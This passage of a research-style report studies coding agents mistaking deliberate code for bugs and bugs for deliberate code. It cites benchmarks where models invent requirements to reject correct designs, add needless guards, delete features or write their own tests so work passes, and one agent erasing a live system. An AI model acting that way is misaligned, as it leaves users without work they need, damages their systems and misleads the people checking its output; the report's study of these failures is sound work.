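Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, let maintainers decide whether each report described a real bug. They tested ten large programs, including PostgreSQL and the GCC compiler, with the same kind of agent as Maaz and colleagues, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had already reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136 reports, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and 68 were pending. The final rejection rate for those 136 could therefore be between 2% and 52%.

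| Study | What it counted | Who decided | Share judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 of one agent's 984 reports | The researchers | 56% |
| Paina and colleagues | 100 findings from each of nine models | A panel of models | 85% |
| Naziri and colleagues | 68 new reports that maintainers had answered | Maintainers | 96% |
| Liu and colleagues | AI-involved reports with a clear verdict | Maintainers | 61% |

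These percentages differ partly because the researchers selected the reports differently. For example, according to Naziri and colleagues, the 50 reports in the first row came from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, so the rate for all 984 may be lower than 56%. Maintainers may also answer the clearest reports soonest, which would make the third row look better than it should. And a report can be wrong for many reasons other than mistaking deliberate code for a bug, such as a faulty test.

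### Reviewers that reject correct designs

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by using code whose correctness is already known. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) does this for hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing chips. It has 114 pairs of designs. Both designs in a pair share one specification, but one passes its tests in simulation and the other fails. Each of 12 models was given one design at a time and had to classify it as correct or incorrect without running it.

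The models together rejected 325 of 1,368 correct designs (24%) and missed 59 of 1,368 buggy ones (4%). The table shows four of them.

| Model | Correct designs rejected | Bugs missed | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 40.4% |

GPT-4.1 missed very few bugs, but only because it rejected most of the code it was given. This shows up in the last column, because a model that rejects everything gets no pairs right.

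Mahmud found three common causes of wrong rejections. Models misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements that the specification didn't contain, or objected to legal features of a newer version of the language. The last two could also lead models to reject deliberately unusual code. Weaker models did better when they had to reason before giving a verdict, with GPT-4.1's accuracy rising from 70% to 86%.

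Models asked to dismiss false alarms can make the opposite error and dismiss real bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports a test on 200 warnings from a bug detector, 160 of them false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs. Codex dismissed 124 of the false alarms but also 18 of the real bugs. In another method, GPT-5.5 only prepared the code for analysis, and a conventional analysis tool decided which warnings to dismiss. This method dismissed 102 false alarms and no real bugs.

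### Patches that break unwritten rules

The reason for unusual code is often known only within a project. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents apply this kind of local knowledge. They used models to extract design rules from past code reviews in six projects, and people checked which rules applied to which tasks. The resulting benchmark, SWE-Shield, has 495 tasks and 1,787 rules. Three models vote on whether each patch follows a rule, breaks it or is unaffected by it. Human experts agreed with the vote in 80.8% of the cases they checked.

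On the tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified, three agents passed the tests 70 to 77% of the time, but they produced a patch that passed the tests and followed every applicable rule in only 26 to 35% of tasks. The other passing patches either broke a rule or had no rule that applied to them. Of all patches, including those that failed the tests, 36 to 43% broke at least one rule. Passing the tests barely predicted whether a patch followed the rules.

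One case comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A developer added `distinct()` to remove duplicate results from a database query. The patch passed the tests and the project accepted it, but developers later reversed it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the original problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used `distinct()` again and passed every test in the benchmark. An agent tidying the current code could replace `Exists()` with `distinct()`, which would be a false fix.

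In another Django task, the project required a file-locking function to catch only `BlockingIOError`, to avoid changing how it treated other errors. The agent's patch caught the much broader `OSError`. Here too, somebody who didn't know the rule could mistake the correct code for an oversight.

Written rules helped a little. When Yu and colleagues showed the agents the relevant rules and asked them to revise their patches, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that broke a rule fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. But most of the models then passed fewer tests. The agents were mainly writing new code, so the figures don't show how often they would damage existing unusual code.

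### Two error rates

A direct test needs a seeded repository, meaning a test repository into which researchers have placed known deliberate oddities. It also needs real defects, so that researchers can count missed fixes. The two main measures would be:

false-fix rate = deliberate oddities whose purpose the agent defeated ÷ deliberate oddities it encountered

missed-fix rate = real defects the agent left in place ÷ real defects it encountered

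An agent has encountered a piece of code if a tool showed it the code, or if one of its edits or commands changed the code. The second condition covers an agent that never opens a test file but damages it by running a formatter on the whole project.

Suppose an agent works on 200 repositories, opens the file with the odd line in 80 of them, and damages the line in 20. Its false-fix rate is 25% (20 of the 80 runs where it opened the file), and it damaged the line in 10% of all runs. Researchers should report both figures, particularly when they compare protections. A warning in an instruction file might make agents more likely to open the file with the odd line, which would lower the false-fix rate even if the number of damaged lines stayed the same.

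Strictly, a missed fix is a defect that the agent mistook for deliberate code, but an agent may also leave a defect because it didn't notice the problem. The agent's reasons are hard to establish, so it seems safer to count every defect it left and to report separately how often it called the code intentional.

### A pair of twins

The best test would put the same odd line in two repositories, one where it is deliberate and one where it is a bug, so that only the evidence elsewhere in the repository differs. An agent that always rewrites the line, or always leaves it alone, would get one of the two wrong. Jin and Chen and Mahmud paired correct code with buggy code in a similar way, but the two versions looked different.

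The earlier example of a temperature sensor can be turned into twins. Both repositories contain this function:

```python
def average_temperature(device):
    readings = read_sensor(device)
    return mean(readings[1:])
```

Both also contain the sensor's manual, which explains that the sensor sends four readings and that the first is never valid. The only difference is in another file. In the deliberate twin, `read_sensor` returns all four readings:

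```python
def read_sensor(device):
    return device.read_all()
```

In the defective twin, it has already removed the bad one:

```python
def read_sensor(device):
    return device.read_all()[1:]
```

There, the `[1:]` in `average_temperature` throws away a good reading. An agent can tell the twins apart only if it reads the manual and follows the call to `read_sensor`.

The visible tests use four identical readings, so they pass whether or not the agent removes the `[1:]`. A hidden test simulates a sensor that sends 85, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. The correct average is 21 in both repositories.

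| | Readings that reach the function | Average with `[1:]` | Average without `[1:]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate twin | 85, 20, 21, 22 | 21 | 37 |
| Defective twin | 20, 21, 22 | 21.5 | 21 |

Before using a pair, the researchers should run the hidden test on the two untouched repositories and on a correctly repaired version of the defective one. They should also ask a few programmers to classify the line in each repository, and drop any pair that the programmers can't tell apart. Such checks can catch mislabeled code. Mahmud found six "buggy" designs that were correct and had failed because of quirks in the simulator. Until they were removed, these designs made up half of the bugs that the models appeared to miss.

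Some deliberate code can't have a twin of this kind. If the reason for a workaround is in another company's program, the two repositories would be identical and no agent could tell which was which. An evaluation should score these cases separately, by whether the agent keeps the code and reports what somebody needs to check.

### Conditions to vary

To find out which protections work, researchers could give each agent the same twins with different intent markers.

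| Condition | What both twins contain |
|---|---|
| No marker | Only the code and the manual |
| Comment | "Skip the first reading, which is invalid", beside the `[1:]` |
| Guard test | A test that replaces `read_sensor` with a fixed list of 85, 20, 21 and 22, and expects 21 |
| Instruction file | A rule to keep the `[1:]`, with the same reason |

The marker has to appear in both twins. If it appeared only in the deliberate one, an agent could get a perfect score by keeping all marked code and editing the rest. In the defective twin, the marker is out of date, because `read_sensor` now removes the bad reading. The experiment would therefore measure both how many false fixes a marker prevents and how many real bugs it leads agents to leave unfixed. This test is especially important for instruction files, because agents readily followed outdated ones in Xu and Wu's experiment.

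Each condition also needs a narrow and a broad task. The narrow task might be to log a message when the average exceeds 30 degrees, and the broad one to clean up the module and fix any bugs. The missed-fix rate makes sense only for the broad task, because the narrow one doesn't include fixing bugs. Recording whether the agent mentioned the defect would still be useful in the narrow task.

Everything else should stay the same, as in Trivedi and Schmitt's *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). They built six pairs of repositories that behaved alike but differed in how tidy the code was. They then ran Claude Code on 33 tasks, repeating each task ten times on each version. The agent wasn't told which version it had, and only the source code differed between the two working environments. Six of the tasks were controls in parts of the project where the two versions matched, so any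 difference there would have pointed to a fault in the experiment. A twin experiment could include pairs of identical repositories for the same purpose.

### Scoring harmless edits

An agent can change the unusual line without doing any harm, for example by renaming `readings` to `values`. It might even improve the deliberate twin by moving the `[1:]` into `read_sensor`. A score based on changed lines would count both edits as false fixes, but both pass the hidden test because the average is still 21.

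Other kinds of unusual code need their own hidden checks, such as a timing tool for a constant-time comparison or a benchmark for a performance trick. For a version pinned because of a licence, two people could grade the agent's edit without knowing which condition it came from.

The scoring has to cover tests, data and configuration files as well as code, unlike Gloaguen and colleagues' count of needless edits. It would also be useful to record deleted comments and weakened guard tests even when the code still works, because the next agent will have less protection against breaking it.

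### Avoiding code that models already know

A benchmark shouldn't include the fast inverse square root from *Quake* or the line that Debian removed from OpenSSL. Models have probably been trained on many explanations of both, so an agent might leave them alone only because it has memorized that they are deliberate. The same agent could do much worse on deliberately unusual code from a little-known project.

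New or private code is safer to test on because the model is less likely to have seen it already. Three of the six pairs that Trivedi and Schmitt built came from private projects for this reason. Researchers can also show a model the odd function on its own and ask why it was written that way. If the model gives the specific reason without seeing the evidence, it may already know the code, and researchers should drop the pair. Defective twins offer some protection because an agent that remembers a line as deliberate will also keep it in the twin, where it should be fixed.

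Entirely invented cases may be too easy. Mahmud compared real bugs in 42 designs with artificial ones made by changing a single operator in the same designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Bug reports that maintainers closed as expected behaviour, like the Easter report, might be a good source of realistic cases. Researchers could keep the structure of such a case and rewrite the code around it.

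### How many cases are needed

If each case is independent, the 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* cases is about:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If an agent's false-fix rate is 65% in 200 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.066, or about 6.6 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 58% and 72%. Halving the margin would require 800 cases. An agent that made no false fixes in 200 cases could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

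The sample size is the number of odd lines the agent encountered. If it opened the file with the odd line in only 100 of 200 repositories, the margin of error at 65% would grow to about 9.3 percentage points.

Comparing two conditions takes more data than estimating one rate. If a comment cuts the false-fix rate from 20% to 10%, an experiment with about 200 cases in each condition would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment of that size would often miss a smaller effect.

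Running the same case several times is a poor substitute for adding more cases, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. In the experiment by Xu and Wu, the 20 runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code came from only 12 of the 40 projects. It tried each project twice, so it must have rewritten code both times in eight of them. If the runs had been independent, we would expect this in only two or three projects. If every repeat gave the same result, running 50 cases four times each would provide no more information than running them once, and the margin of error on a measured rate of 65% would be about 13 points.

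A full experiment with 200 pairs of twins, four marker conditions and two tasks would take 3,200 runs per agent, since each pair has two repositories. A smaller first experiment would take 800 runs per agent if it used only the broad task and only two of the marker conditions, no marker and a comment.

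## What false fixes cost, and when to edit, keep or ask

A false-fix rate doesn't measure how much damage an agent does, because some false fixes waste a few minutes and others do a great deal of harm. Whether an agent should edit a suspicious line depends on how likely the line is to be a bug, how much harm a wrong edit would do, and how much harm would come from leaving a real bug or dead code in place.

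### What makes up the cost

If a reviewer catches a false fix, dealing with it takes only the time to read it and explain the problem. If nobody catches it, somebody later has to trace a symptom back to the edit, restore the old code and release the program again. Until then, the edit may do harm every day. People may also stop trusting the agent and take longer to check all its work.

Leaving trust aside, the expected cost of one false fix is:

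q × review + (1 − q) × (diagnosis and reversal + daily harm × days live)

Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance (*q*) of catching a false fix, and each catch costs $20 of review time. Suppose also that a missed false fix costs $500 to diagnose and reverse, and does $1,000 of harm a day until somebody notices it. If that takes one day, the expected cost is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1,500 = $316. If it takes 30 days, the expected cost is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30,500 = $6,116.

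The delay matters most for security and compatibility code, because the team that made the edit may see nothing wrong. A timing leak produces no error message, and the first person to notice it may be an attacker. A compatibility failure happens in somebody else's program, and its users have to work out the cause before they can report it.

Restoring the code may not undo the harm. Debian's weak keys stayed in use long after Debian repaired OpenSSL. If an agent corrects an odd data format, new users may start relying on the corrected version, and restoring the old one will then break their programs. The loss of a performance trick is usually easier to undo, since the program speeds up again once somebody restores the trick.

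### Documented incidents

First-hand accounts of agents undoing deliberate code are rare, and the two closest cases both leave something in doubt.

*Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports a talk in which the developer Sasha Levin said that a language model had written an entire 2025 Linux kernel patch, including its description. The patch moved a table of events to a newer programming interface but dropped the marker `__read_mostly`, which saves time by keeping rarely changed data apart from data that changes often. Another version of the new interface would have kept the marker.

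A reader of the article noticed the loss and quoted the changed line in a comment. Levin replied that he had missed it too, although he had reviewed and tested the patch and had written the file that defines the new interface. The maintainer who accepted the patch, commenting as nevets (2025) in *ReviewGPT*, had assumed that Levin wrote it and that he wouldn't have removed the marker without saying so.

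Removing the marker probably did little harm. The maintainer thought it could likely go, because the table wasn't critical to performance, but that its removal should have been a separate patch. The greater harm was to trust. The maintainer learned from the article that a model had written the patch, and said they would have looked more closely had they known. The model seems to have dropped the marker by accident while rewriting the line, rather than removing it as a supposed bug.

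The other case did more damage, but it may not have involved an agent's edit. In June 2026, a change to one of Snowflake's public repositories replaced safe but roundabout code that handled the titles of bug reports. The old code put the title in an environment variable, so the shell treated it as plain text. The new code put it directly into a shell script, where a title containing a quotation mark could end the quoted text and start a command. The script included a step to neutralise quotation marks, but GitHub inserted the title before that step ran.

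According to Wiz (2026), the security company that found the flaw, the change went live on 18 June and GitHub's security scan didn't flag it. Five days later, Wiz's automated tool used the flaw to get a password-like token that gave read access to Snowflake's internal project tracker. Snowflake restored the old pattern the same day and found no sign that anyone else had got in. Wiz first linked the flaw to GitHub's Copilot. It later clarified that Copilot had checked the change without noticing the problem, and that it was unclear whether AI had helped to write the change.

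Most of the better-known accidents with coding agents did not involve deliberately unusual code. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that erased a live system because a mistake in setting up a new laptop confused it about what was safe to delete. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) discusses a model that changed `break` to `continue` while moving code between files, causing an infinite loop.

The lack of clear cases could mean that serious false fixes are rare. It could also mean that people who find one record it as an ordinary bug, without asking whether an agent mistook the old code for a defect.

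### What happens to agents' code later

If agents often made false fixes, people might change agents' code sooner than other code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reviews several studies of this, which disagree. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than lines from every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found that human and agent lines lasted about equally long, but that agents' lines received more bug fixes.

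Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the method. They followed 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 repositories, and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. The result for Devin, which works with less supervision, depended on whether they treated every line as independent. When they did, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed people or agents changing Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only three did, no more than chance would produce.

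It is also hard to tell why code changed. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a program sorted changes by keywords in their commit messages. One version matched `auth` inside "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits, and so greatly overstated how much preventive work agents' code needed.

Even a perfect survival study would reveal little about false fixes, because it tracks the lines that agents added, while a false fix does harm by removing something. If an agent replaces `compare_digest` with `==` and nobody notices, the new line may last for years and count as durable code. A better study would track the lines that agents deleted and look for those that somebody later restored, though it would still miss any false fix that nobody had found.

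Researchers can also look for lasting damage by testing whether agents' edits make later work harder. For *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agents' own.

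Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own changes than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14 points when all the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass. In two thirds of the runs that started from an agent's own changes, the code already failed some of those tests, and only 1.9% of these runs ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, the agents did about as well as with the developers' code.

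This suggests that if a false fix breaks a test, later agents will probably leave it broken. The result is less reassuring about false fixes that the tests miss, because Pan and colleagues would have counted code containing them as sound, and their next tasks may not have depended on whatever those fixes removed. In the earlier experiment where agents rewrote single functions, some differences that the existing tests missed caused the next task to fail.

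### Leaving in place what should go

Developers also complain that agents are too cautious. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern* describes agents that assume any code they find is there for a reason. An agent may add a fallback to support a feature that the developer wrote yesterday and is now trying to replace. The next agent treats the fallback as essential too, and the restrictions pile up until removing any of them takes a lot of work.

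Suppose PayCo repairs its server, every version the shop uses now accepts rapid requests, and a developer asks an agent to stop delaying refunds. Instead of deleting the delay, the agent writes:

```python
if payco_needs_delay():
    time.sleep(0.5)
```

Refunds are now fast, so the tests pass. But the project has an extra function to maintain, and the next reader has to find out whether the delay is ever needed.

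*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* calls this pattern "Guard-and-Go" and found it in 29% of the passing patches it examined from five models on SWE-bench Verified. In an average task that all five solved, the models left in place 28 to 35% of the lines that the developers had deleted. They usually found the right file, so poor searching explains only part of this. Some of the remaining lines may have been harmless, because the developers' patch isn't the only correct one.

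Ordinary tests rarely check that old code was removed. For 34 tasks that involved a lot of deletion, the researchers added a check that failed if a particular piece of old code was still there. Four newer models passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts, but passed both the tests and the new check in only 41.9%.

The paper also introduces CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks where the correct edit only deletes text. The model receives the complete file and a short request. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 74%. The researchers chose difficult deletions, each in at least three separate places, so models should do better on simpler ones.

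Agents have more trouble when they have to find the old code themselves. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put deleted code back into newer versions of 34 Python projects, where it made tests fail. They then asked agents to remove it and get everything working again. GPT-6 Astra did best, deleting about 76% of the old lines on average, but it fully succeeded in only 23% of 200 tasks. The standard was strict, since a typical task required removing about 257 lines from 16 files, and one failing test file was enough to fail the task.

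Yuan and colleagues then gave three other models 40 of the tasks and asked them only to repair the broken functions, with no mention of cleanup. The share of old lines deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. The share of failing test files repaired changed much less, so the agents had mostly found ways to work around the old code.

### How one agent makes both errors

An agent can edit too much and preserve too much in the same patch. Adding a guard around old code lets it act on its tendency to do something without deciding whether to remove anything. The patch is then too large, and the code that should have been removed is still there.

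An agent may also not know which code matters. In RepoClean, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method for saving an object and wrote a new method to go with it. Kimi K3 deleted a method the project still needed, then wrote its own test to confirm the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's existing tests failed. Overall, the seven models broke at least one working test file in 115 of 791 runs (about 15%), and in 72 of those runs they also repaired something.

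Reducing unfinished edits can make unnecessary edits more common. On CanItDelete, GPT-4.1 left required deletions unfinished in 114 tasks, compared with 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol made all the required deletions and then spoiled the result with another edit in 32 tasks, compared with 14 for GPT-4.1. Even when given the exact lines to delete, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 80.5% of tasks, and it failed mostly by deleting too much or adding code.

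Adding deletion examples to a small model's training produced a similar trade-off. The model left deletions unfinished in 66.5% of tasks, down from 80.4%, but deleted too much in 16.8%, up from 10.6%.

An agent's repairs also depend on what is checked. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to repair code that broke a project's rules, and they often removed the whole feature instead. Claude Sonnet did this in 31 runs when working alone and in 29 when a checker reported only the rule violations. When the checker also reported removed features, the number fell to two.

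Even a developer would sometimes struggle to decide which code to remove. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agents' removals of logging code with the changes developers had made. The agents nearly always produced valid code, but they often removed different lines than the developers had or changed unrelated ones.

### A rule for editing, keeping or asking

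Let *p* be the chance that an odd piece of code is a bug, *B* the gain from fixing it if it is, and *C* the cost of a false fix if it isn't. Keeping the code changes nothing, so its value is 0. The expected value of editing is:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is above zero when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 1 and C is 9, the agent should edit only if the chance of a bug is above 90%. At 80%, the expected value of editing is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, even though the agent would usually be right.

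The agent can also ask somebody. If the answer is always right, the agent edits only real bugs, so asking has a value of p × B − A, where *A* is the penalty for asking. Asking is better than keeping when p is above A ÷ B, and better than editing when p is below 1 − A ÷ C. With A at 0.1, asking is best when p is between 10% and about 98.9%.

| Chance of a bug | Value of editing | Value of keeping | Value of asking | Best choice |
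|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.5 | 0 | −0.05 | Keep |
| 50% | −4 | 0 | 0.4 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.89 | Edit |

The range where asking is best narrows as the penalty for asking rises. At a penalty of 0.5, it runs only from 50% to about 94%. At 0.9 or more, asking is never the best choice.

The value of asking falls quickly as answers become less reliable. Suppose the chance of a bug is 50% and the person answering is right 90% of the time. The agent then gains 0.45 from fixing real bugs but loses 0.45 on false fixes. Subtracting 0.1 for asking leaves a net loss of 0.1, so the agent would do better to keep the code without asking. A question should therefore include the surrounding function, what the agent has checked and what the edit would change. The Debian maintainer asked before editing OpenSSL but didn't include that context.

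Checking the history, the callers and the tests works like asking at a very low price, so it should usually come first.

The hardest number to estimate is p. An agent's confidence is a poor guide, given that only 56% of the reports Maaz and colleagues checked described real bugs. AI-written code makes p even harder to estimate. In the essay *Chesterton's Fence is no more*, a developer describes code that retries a simple database request with growing delays. The developer would once have assumed that somebody added the retries after a failure, but a model had over-engineered the code. The developer concludes that we should treat any behaviour without a test as unnecessary. This rule goes too far because it would let an agent delete most timing protections and many compatibility workarounds.

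C is easier to change. A guard test that catches a false fix before release prevents most of the harm. If the test lowers C from 9 to 1, the agent can edit when the chance of a bug is above 50%, so good guard tests also make it easier to fix real bugs.

### A typo, a pinned library and a cryptographic routine

The figures below are invented, and asking costs 0.1 in each case.

| Suspicious code | p | B | C | Edit beats keep above | Best choice |
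|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pasword" in an error message | 98% | 1 | 1 | 50% | Edit |
| An old library version pinned without a reason | 80% | 1 | 5 | 83% | Ask |
| `compare_digest` where `==` gives the same result | 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 99.99% | Keep |

The misspelled message is probably a mistake, and the old spelling would be easy to restore. C is much higher for a misspelled data field, such as `adress` in the warehouse example, because another company's program may depend on the spelling, so the agent should ask.

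For the pinned library, the answer changes if the old version has a serious security flaw. If B rises to 20, editing is better than keeping whenever p is above 20%. Asking is still slightly better than editing if someone can reply immediately. But the project is exposed while the agent waits, which makes asking more harmful. Once that harm exceeds (1 − p) × C, which is 1 here, the agent should upgrade without waiting, provided the upgrade is part of its task.

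For the cryptographic routine, even a question would waste somebody's time, since the project could gain at most slightly tidier code. Some security code is still worth editing. If the module compared a secret using `==`, even a small chance of a real leak would justify the edit, because the gain from fixing it would be large.

### Reporting without editing

An agent can also finish its task, leave the odd code in place and describe it in the final reply. Unlike a question, this doesn't hold up the work, but if the code is a bug, it stays until somebody reads the reply and fixes it.

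This is usually best when the odd code is outside the task, when the agent is running unattended, or when the evidence is in a system it can't reach. In the experiment with outdated instruction files, one added sentence was enough for agents to report the conflicts in every run and rewrite no existing code. For the PayCo delay, a useful report might be:

> `refunds.py` waits half a second before each refund. I found no explanation in the code or its history, so I left it unchanged. You could check whether the delay is still needed by sending PayCo several test requests without it.

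A report is a weak response to a bug that is doing serious harm now, such as the missing permission check that lets customers delete each other's orders. The agent should ask about such a bug at once, or fix it if its task allows. Reports also take time to read, and people will start to ignore them if an agent lists every unusual line. As with asking, the agent should report only when p × B is greater than the value of the reader's time.

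If the agent edits code whose purpose is uncertain, it should put that edit in its own commit and explain what it removed, as the kernel maintainer wanted for `__read_mostly`. This makes a reviewer more likely to notice the change, and anyone who later finds that the old code was needed can restore it without undoing the rest of the work.
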